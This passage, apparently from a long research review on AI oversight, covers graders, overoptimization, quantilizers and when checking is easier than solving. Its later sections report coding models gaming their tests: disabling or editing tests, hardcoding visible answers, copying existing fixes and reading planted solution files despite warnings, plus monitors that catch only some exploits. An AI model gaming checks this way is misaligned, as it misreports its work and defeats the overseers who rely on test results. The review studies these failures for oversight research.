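A grader with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gets half of the improvement that a perfect grader would get from the same $N$ outputs. In simulation, the figure was 50.2% at $N$ = 4,096. Improvement slows so much as $N$ grows that making up the other half takes many more outputs. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs with this grader gives about the same improvement as choosing the best of 12 with a perfect one.

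How much that matters depends on how exacting the task is. In the same bell-curve model, the output that the half-correlated grader picks from 1,000 has roughly these chances of being good enough:

| Acceptable outputs | Chance that the chosen output is acceptable |
|---|---|
| The best half | 97% |
| The best tenth | 65% |
| The best hundredth | 21% |
| The best thousandth | 5% |

A perfect grader would have a 63% chance of picking an acceptable output in the last row, because sometimes none of the 1,000 outputs is in the best thousandth. If half of all outputs are acceptable, even a mediocre grader is good enough. This is the clearest theoretical argument that oversight is easier when many outputs are acceptable, although it assumes that both tasks have equally good graders.

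The bell-curve model is also optimistic, because in it stronger selection never makes the result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that it can. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then selected outputs that the smaller models scored highly. As selection got stronger, the large model's scores for these outputs rose, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. They call this overoptimization.

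They measured selection by how far it moves the distribution of outputs from the model's original one, using a quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-$N$ it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. This curve rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls after that. They fitted it to data up to $N$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

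The curve limits how rare an output one can safely look for. If a reward model's curve peaks at $d$ = 2, the best $N$ is about 150. That gives a good chance of finding an output of density 0.01, but only about one chance in seven of finding one of density 0.001. A larger $N$ would produce more good candidates, but the output with the highest reward-model score would be worse on average.

The prompts in this experiment were general instructions of many kinds, so overoptimization isn't limited to exacting tasks. When acceptable outputs are common, the overseer can stop optimizing early, but developers don't automatically do so. Reinforcement learning keeps rewarding any difference in score between two responses, even when both are acceptable, so long training can push a model past the peak on an easy task too.

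A better reward model moves the peak outwards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For a developer looking for rarer outputs to benefit from ten times as many samples, human judges would therefore have to make at least ten times as many comparisons, or a hundred times as many by the more cautious of the paper's two bounds.

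Whether quality falls or just stops rising seems to depend on the grader and the task. Reddy and Karmakar also tested selection on small programs, scoring each by the share of test inputs on which it gave the right output. One grader ran the programs, while the other had learned to predict the score from surface features, such as which instructions appear. With very short programs, selection by running them raised the average score from 0.08 at $N$ = 1 to 0.83 at $N$ = 2,048. With the learned grader, the average score peaked at around $N$ = 512 and had dropped to 0.10 by $N$ = 2,048.

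In a larger version, with about ten billion possible programs, the fall didn't recur. The weak grader's results levelled off, and a stronger learned grader's were still improving at $N$ = 4,096. The simple formula also failed there, since the weak grader's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the truth but its choices were worth only 0.32 as much as a perfect grader's. Unlike random noise, its errors had patterns that could be exploited by selection.

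Reddy and Karmakar then had Claude models judge real Python code without running it. On one set of problems, the weaker judge's choices were worth 84% as much as a perfect grader's when it chose between two programs, but 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge's performance fell less, and that drop could have been due to chance. No model had tried to deceive the judges. Ordinary mistakes can cause this kind of decline because selection favours the mistakes that look best.

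### Selecting less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage in a 2016 paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system with the goal of curing cancer. Giving people some other fatal illness might score well because it reduces cancer rates, but humans would hardly ever do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

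The guarantee takes two steps. If the trusted distribution gives an action $a$ the probability $D(a)$, then restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ can raise that probability to at most $D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that the action does and the score ignores. The expected harm satisfies

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. Picking from the top tenth can do at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, however badly someone has designed the score. Best-of-$N$ sampling from the same distribution has a similar bound, since an action has to turn up among the $N$ samples before the system can choose it. It can multiply the expected harm by at most $N$.

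These bounds help less when acceptable outputs are rare. Even if the score ranks every action correctly, a random pick from the top fraction $q$ has only a $p/q$ chance of being acceptable when $q$ is larger than $p$. With a density of $p$ = 0.001 and $q$ = 0.1, that chance is 1%. Getting an acceptable output reliably requires lowering $q$ to about $p$, which raises the bound on harm to about $1/p$.

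Suppose the trusted distribution consists of the actions a company's engineers would take on a server, and one action in 100,000 causes a million-dollar outage, for an average cost of $10 per action. If half of the actions would complete the task, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.5 has an expected cost of at most $20. If only one in a thousand would, $q$ has to be about 0.001 and the limit rises to $10,000. The actual expected cost reaches the limit only if all of the disastrous actions are among the highest-scoring ones, which a badly designed score could easily cause.

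*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. The guarantee requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the score counts. With that limit, no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the good and the harm left out of the score can both be unlimited, only imitating the trusted behaviour has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed scores. They did better than full optimisation in all three, but clearly beat imitation in only one, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop.

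Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 that makes ten choices can make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times more likely, because each choice can multiply its probability by up to ten. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the density of acceptable outputs under the trusted distribution, regardless of what a more capable model could achieve. If skilled engineers succeed at an exacting repair one time in three, $q$ can be a third and the expected harm at most triples. If they succeed only once in a thousand attempts, the overseer has to accept a much weaker guarantee or find a trusted source that succeeds more often.

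## On which tasks do models check better than they solve?

A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, because the checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Checking the facts in an essay, though, can take longer than writing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei bases what he calls verifier's law on such differences. The law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

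Wei sets five conditions for a task to be easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions to the same problem are easy to rank by quality.

None of these conditions is about the number of acceptable outputs. The first is about agreement, and people agree on which numbers are odd, though there are infinitely many, as readily as they agree on the value of 17 times 23. The second and third are about the resources that checking takes, and the fourth is about the grader's errors. Only the last requires variety, because solutions can't be ranked unless they differ in quality. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, a problem tackled by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses elaborate guess-and-check.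 Countless arrangements are possible, and they can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon.

Wei adds that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or test cases, can make checking easier. This preparation is harder when many answers are acceptable. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players will confirm many answers, but somebody still has to look up the others.

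Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But Wei also expects hard-to-verify benchmarks to struggle for popularity, so there are few of them to compare with the easy ones. Wei's law is also about training, and a task can be easy to train on even if models are no better at checking it than at doing it. Several research groups have measured both abilities directly.

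### Puzzles, sums and recall

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions. The models answered the questions and judged both their own answers and those of other models. The researchers measured how useful the judgements were by verifier gain, the expected improvement in accuracy if a solver keeps trying until the checker passes an answer. It equals the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If the solver is right 40% of the time, and the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, two thirds of the passed answers are correct, for a gain of 27 points. A checker that passes everything has a gain of zero. The researchers also ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts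 per question, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvements well.

The question sets fell into two clusters. Checking helped more on Sudoku, 3SAT, school word problems and the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It helped less on matrix products, commonsense questions and three sets of exam questions that test knowledge. (In a 3SAT puzzle, the solver assigns true or false to each of several letters so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.) Lu and colleagues explain that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but far less to check, whereas a matrix product has no such shortcut and checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it.

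The explanation needs some correction, because matrix products do have a shortcut, which Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. To check whether $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, one picks a random vector $x$ and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. The two will almost always differ if $C$ is wrong. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes 30,000 multiplications instead of a million. But the study used 4-by-4 matrices, for which it takes 48 instead of 64, so there was little to gain.

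The puzzles were small too. One of the 3SAT examples has four letters and six clauses, and the letter d appears in every clause without a "not". Making d true solves the puzzle whatever the other letters are, so 8 of the 16 possible answers are correct. Exponential solving time hardly matters at this size. But small puzzles, like large ones, have a simple routine for checking an answer that requires no insight into how to find it.

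The number of acceptable answers does not seem to explain the clusters. The word problems and AIME questions are in the cluster that gained more, yet they have only one correct answer each, like the matrix products and knowledge questions in the other cluster. The researchers allowed several correct answers for Sudoku and 3SAT, which also gained more. But the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells out of 81, and a grid that full nearly always has a single solution.

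In the earlier paper *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues gave models 288 Sudokus on a 4-by-4 grid, each with exactly one solution. Some models improved their accuracy by 50% to 300% by checking their own answers, a larger gain than in mathematics. Smaller models didn't improve on the Sudokus, although most models did on school word problems. The researchers suspect that training data contains many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudokus, so the smaller models may have been unable to carry out the check, even though it is short.

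The gap also depends on which model does the checking. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them, because models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble what they would have written. Models trained to reason at length gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one such family, Qwen3, and in 1–2% of those from two older families. A model that has already checked its work while solving may show no gap, even on a task that is easy to check.

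### Proofs, one step at a time

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple explanation of why proofs should be easier to check than to find. The solver has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while the checker only has to test whether a given chain is valid. If there were five possible moves at each of ten steps, the solver would have nearly ten million possible chains to search, but the checker would only have to test the ten steps of the chain it was given.

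That only helps if the checker can judge each step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer to compare. Such problems have many valid proofs, but a single wrong step makes a proof invalid. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or built on an earlier one. They judged 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

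Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

For its checking rate to beat its solving rate, a model only has to do better than approving every step. A model that approved every step would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that were correct, so its two rates would be equal.

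Judging by the researchers' scores for all 1,860 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 passed over 97% of the correct steps but also 56% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 88% of the correct steps and about a fifth of the wrong ones. Of the 29 checkers in the study, the weakest passed nearly every step, and those better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher. Checking a proof therefore seems to take some of the same skill as finding one, though it may take less.

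Checkers did better when they reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-120B's score, which combines the share of correct steps it passed with the share of wrong steps it caught, rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements by a smaller version of the model had almost no effect.

### Recognising a fact

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled. Davidson and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models, because Song and colleagues had found no gap between checking and answering on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson's team invented 150 facts, such as that a fictitious drug cures a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact. All eight learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and in most cases the gap closed with further training. The researchers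 suggest that the earlier study found no gap because its models had already learned the facts it tested thoroughly.

They then tested commercial models on stock market closing levels, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 gave the right answer 45% of the time and correctly judged 73% of statements as true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%.

Guessing inflates these gaps, because a guess is right 50% of the time on a true-or-false question but almost never on a basketball score. If GPT 5.4 recognised only the 45% of facts it could recall and guessed about the rest, it would judge 45% + 27.5% = 72.5% of statements correctly, almost exactly its real score. The same calculation for Gemini gives 82.5%. The smallest GPT 5.4 model recalled nothing and judged 39% of statements correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, yet it has a gap of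 39 points on the researchers' uncorrected measure.

Models seem to be better at checking facts they have partly learned than at recalling them. GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores of basketball games from around 2013. If it had only guessed on the rest, it would have judged about 75% of statements about the scores correctly, but it judged 84% correctly.

More reasoning didn't help much here, raising GPT 5.4's checking score from 73% to 75%. The model accepted more of the true statements but also slightly more of the false ones. A checker can go through the steps of a proof again, but a model checking a fact without a reference work can only rely on its memory, which can be out of date. When the researchers replaced one of their invented facts with a new version, the models recalled only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

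### Choosing the better story

Creative writing has a great many acceptable outputs and no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between solving and checking is wider there than in other fields. A story has to be new as well as good, so the writer must search beyond familiar solutions, while a reader only has to judge the result. The argument is informal, and it overlooks how much a reader needs to know to judge novelty, since a stale plot can seem original to someone who hasn't seen it before. The researchers also didn't measure the gap in other fields, so their experiments can't show that it is wider in creative writing.

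The experiments show that small models can pick out their own better stories. Two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half of the time. This advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was greater for the larger of the two small models.

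The researchers then trained the smaller model on its own judgements. A frozen copy compared pairs of stories by the model in training, at first only on whether they followed the prompt. The researchers added a criterion every 100 steps until there were thirteen. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time.

The annotators' verdict is good evidence that the model's judgement had some value by human standards. The selection test is weaker evidence, because it only shows that a small model's preferences resemble those of GPT-5.2, and the two may share some blind spots. Judges also disagreed about the trained model. Claude 4.5 Opus, scoring against a rubric, gave its stories 40.0 points out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

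Motwani and colleagues also derive a formula for how much a judge adds by choosing the better of two outputs. The average improvement in quality is

$$\text{gap} = \mu \times \nu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two outputs and $\nu$ is the judge's skill, meaning how much more often than half the time it prefers the better one, with large differences counting for more. A perfect judge has a skill of ½.

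The formula's result depends on the density of acceptable outputs, $p$. If every output is simply acceptable or unacceptable, two outputs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so even a perfect judge choosing between them raises the chance of an acceptable output by only $p(1-p)$. That is 25 percentage points at a density of 0.5, but less than 5 at 0.95 and about 1 at 0.01. When nearly all outputs are acceptable, the gain is small because there is little left to improve, however easy the outputs are to check. The gains that Lu and colleagues measured are similarly limited to at most $1-p$, so some of the differences between their tasks may reflect how often the solvers were right.

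### Many answers or a short check

The table compares the tasks by the number of acceptable answers and by whether checking an answer can be shorter than solving the problem.

| Task | Acceptable answers | Is there a shorter check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | One, or nearly always one | Yes | Large gains for models that can carry out the check |
| 3SAT | Often several | Yes | Larger gains |
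| School and competition mathematics | One | Sometimes | Larger gains |
| 4-by-4 matrix product | One | Barely | Smaller gains |
| Knowledge questions | One | No | Smaller gains |
| Olympiad proofs | Many | Yes, if the checker can judge each step | Strong models catch most errors, weak ones few |
| Stock, sports and lottery records | One | No | A gap for partly learned facts |
| Short stories | Many | No fixed procedure | Models can pick out their better stories |

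The number of acceptable answers doesn't explain the pattern. Sudokus and matrix products each have one acceptable answer, but checking helps much more with Sudokus. The theory predicts this, since having more acceptable answers shortens the search for one but doesn't make any single answer easier to check. Whether a task has a short checking procedure explains more of the results, but such a procedure isn't strictly necessary. The models chose between stories better than chance without a fixed procedure.

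All of these studies depend on knowing which answers are right. Lu and colleagues chose tasks with known answers for this reason, and Davidson and colleagues used invented facts and published records. For the olympiad proofs, experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 solutions. The stories had no answer key, so the selection test used GPT-5.2's judgments as the key.

These methods need known answers, and researchers can get reliable ones only for tasks that somebody can check, so the evidence is skewed towards tasks that are easy to check. The hardest fuzzy tasks are missing altogether. For example, when the task is to judge what an experiment shows, experts may still disagree about the right conclusion after two and a half hours, which leaves researchers with nothing to score a checker's verdict against. A model might be better at spotting a flawed conclusion than at drawing a sound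 one, but none of these methods could detect that.

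## What goes wrong when code is judged by tests?

Testers can check whether a program works without knowing the right program in advance. But they have to choose the test inputs and the expected results, which cover a tiny part of what a program can do.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
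    for item in items:
        if not result or item != result[-1]:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

The programmer tries the function on the lists 1, 1, 2 and 3, 3, 3. It returns 1, 2 for the first and 3 for the second, as expected. But the function compares each item only with the last one it kept, so it leaves 1, 2, 1 unchanged instead of removing the second 1. Of the thousand possible lists of three digits, it fails on the 90 whose first and last digits match and whose middle digit is different. Thirty lists chosen at random would expose this mistake 94% of the time, but they would almost certainly miss one that affected a single list in a million.

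Now suppose the programmer adds a test with the list 2, 1, 2 and expects the result 2, 1, because their own solution keeps items in order of first appearance. This test catches the faulty function, which removes a false accept. But it introduces a false reject, because it also fails a function that removes every duplicate and returns the rest in ascending order, even though the request didn't mention order.

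Tests that check too little accept functions outside the acceptable set, and tests that check too much reject functions inside it. Better tests can reduce both errors, but they don't help if a model with access to the programmer's files interferes with the testing. The model could alter the tests so that any function passes, and the results would no longer show whether a function is correct. It could also copy the programmer's own solution, which is correct and ought to pass, so the objection is to how the model obtained it.

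### Wrong programs that pass

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue and leaves everything else working. The project's developers had already fixed the issue, and their patch serves as the reference.

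*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong patch. For each of 49 problems, an AI attacker saw the issue, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue.

A patch that a model intended to be wrong may still be correct, so Rajan compared every patch that passed the tests with the reference. A text comparison removed patches that matched the reference except in trivial details. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran both the patch and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan counted the problem as hackable if any result differed.

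Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that passed the tests on 14 of the 49 problems, but on three of these its only passing patches were identical to the reference. The other 11, or 22% of the 49, were hackable. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the attacker, an average of 58% were hackable over three runs. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, which fits Iyengar's finding that more of a stronger model's wrong programs pass the same tests.

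Rajan also ran Sonnet 5.5 without showing it any of the reference patch. In 31% of cases, the passing patch it wrote as an exploit was still the reference patch. The model may have memorized it from its training data, or the correct change may have been the shortest way to pass. In this version, 32% of the problems were hackable. That figure is probably a better guide to training, where the model doesn't see the reference either.

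Even these rates may be too high, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates with the excerpt shown to 22% for Sonnet 5.5 and 8% for Sonnet 4.

Deliberate attacks show what tests permit, but not how often wrong patches pass when a model is trying to solve the problem. To study this, Rajan used SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 recorded runs that its developers had used to train a coding model. They kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Of the 873 patches that Rajan ran beside the reference, 61% behaved differently from it on at least one input, and 19% did so on an input that the issue described. But an AI reviewer judged only 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Many of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order or format, and in 15 cases the model's patch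 followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

A second AI reviewer was stricter. According to both reviewers, 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and according to at least one, 10.5% were. In two other public training sets, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these patches, so the rates depend on how well the AI reviewers understood the issues.

Two audits of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, found very different error rates among patches that had passed its tests. Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%, while an audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing runs. But 40% of the patches Rajan checked gave a different answer from the reference solution on a requirement in the instructions. Rajan counted such a patch as wrong only if three AI verdicts agreed, whereas TestJack used new tests and rejected any patch that failed a test the reference passed.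 The audits covered different models and runs, but much of the gap probably comes from how each decided which differences were errors.

Some requirements are hard to put into a test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch when they decided whether they would merge it.

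The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

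The models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. Maintainers also disagree about what makes code good enough to merge, as the low acceptance rate for human patches suggests. Even an exacting task therefore has a part with no clear standard, which the tests don't measure.

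### Right programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on tests that reject correct code. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems reviewed, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

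One task was to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before any test can run it. In another task, the reference patch fixed three issues with a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

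The engineers selected problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. That is well above the 5–10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI.

A model can pass tests this strict by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this parameter from a later version of the software. A model that had never seen the original fix could have failed the tests with an equally good patch.

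METR found fewer false rejects. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. The sample is small, and the two findings are compatible. A problem can have unfair tests, and the patches that models write for it can still be wrong. The maintainers may also have rejected a working patch because of its style.

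After that audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI investigators supervised by a researcher marked 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had incomplete or misleading instructions. The engineers marked 9.4% of all tasks as broken mainly because their tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% for the AI investigators.

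The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. It could have passed them with incomplete patches when the tests checked too little, or by guessing or remembering details that the instructions left out.

### Repairing the tests

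Adding tests can stop wrong programs from passing, but it can also make correct ones fail, as the example of the duplicates shows. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to catch the wrong patches from the first attack. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct reference patch. Rajan examined six faulty tests closely and found a specific bug in each, such as importing code from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of the documented behavior.

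An AI judge was unreliable at checking the repairs. In one version of the experiment, it concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable problems. When Rajan ran the tests on both the wrong patches and the reference, he found that only one of the eight had been repaired. The first version of the audit, published in June 2026, relied on the judge and reported nine successful repairs out of eleven. It also counted as hackable the three problems whose only passing patches were the reference.

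The later versions keep a new test only if the reference passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. Each test rules out a known wrong patch and perhaps some similar ones, but other wrong patches may still pass. A formal specification could cover every input. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of the 100 tasks it tried. One of these patches was just a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

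### How training spreads cheating

A table of stored answers is a wrong program, and a test with a new query would expose it. Changing the tests is a different kind of exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to study how models learn it. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 16 from 2, 3 and 5 with (3 + 5) × 2. One file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model can edit both, so it can pass by finding the answer, changing the problem or disabling the test. The researchers check the original problem separately, so they know exactly when a model has passed without solving it.

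The researchers first trained eight open models with a reward for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then added a preparatory round of training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this preparation, several models that had not cheated before began to do so within 100 steps of reward training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the preparatory data, its rate stayed near zero.

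The group calculation used to train *Olmo 3* shows how a rare exploit can spread. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one cheats and passes, three pass honestly and four fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the cheating attempt gets +0.5, the same as each honest success. But the seven honest attempts together average

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.5}{7} \approx -0.07$$

Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest attempts overall slightly less likely. The effect is larger on harder problems, where more honest attempts fail.

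A small number of bad examples doesn't always have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B rarely cheated, even after the same preparation, and some smaller models cheated on less than a fifth of problems. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time and varied the share that showed cheating. Three small models all began cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

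The behaviour also spread to other programming tasks. The researchers gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the programs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. This model had disabled the test in the number game, but on HumanEval the models wrote the visible answers into their programs. An AI monitor identified these cases, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase, though.

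### Looking up the answer

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) measured how often a coding model looked for shortcuts while working on training problems taken from real software projects. The team had removed later fixes from each project's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. The model still retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs. These runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs.

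Other kinds of interference were more common but less successful. For example, the model tampered with the testing software in 8.25% of runs, and only 41.47% of those passed. Models may turn to tampering when they are already failing, so this doesn't prove that tampering lowers the chance of success. For the same reason, the 12-point difference could understate the benefit of finding a solution.

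Models can rely on retrieval far more when the answer is easier to find. Jain, of the coding tool company Cursor, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the project's history. The retrieved patches may well have been correct, but retrieving them provides little evidence that a model can fix problems nobody has solved, which is what a benchmark built from old issues is meant to measure.

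The Qwen Team also trained a model with a monitor that searched each run for signs of shortcuts and lowered the reward when it found them. The monitor relied on human-readable records of commands, file changes and internet use. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
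| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, which passed more often but solved fewer problems honestly. One weakness of the results is that the same kind of monitor both trained the model and measured its behaviour, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts throughout training and adding them to the monitor.

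AI judges are not especially good at detecting exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained an exploit. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score averages how well a judge identifies exploits and how well it identifies honest work, and random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix. The test may be harder than ordinary monitoring, since the researchers told the model that wrote the sessions to make the exploits difficult to notice.

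### Planted shortcuts and impossible tasks

Researchers who plant a shortcut themselves don't need a judge to detect its use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder with the solution and tests to each of 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Software records whether the model opens those files. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened them, under three of the five sets of instructions.

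| Model | No warning | General warning to avoid shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 16% |

The rates without a warning are hard to interpret because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution and offered to start again without it, which is closer to using whatever is available than to deception.

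The general warning is a better test because it was an instruction to avoid unintended ways of solving the task. It is also more realistic, since a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't list undiscovered shortcuts. Four of the five models used the planted files about half as often after this warning, but none stopped. Models used the files more on harder tasks. All these rates are minimums for cheating overall, because the software recorded only the planted shortcuts.

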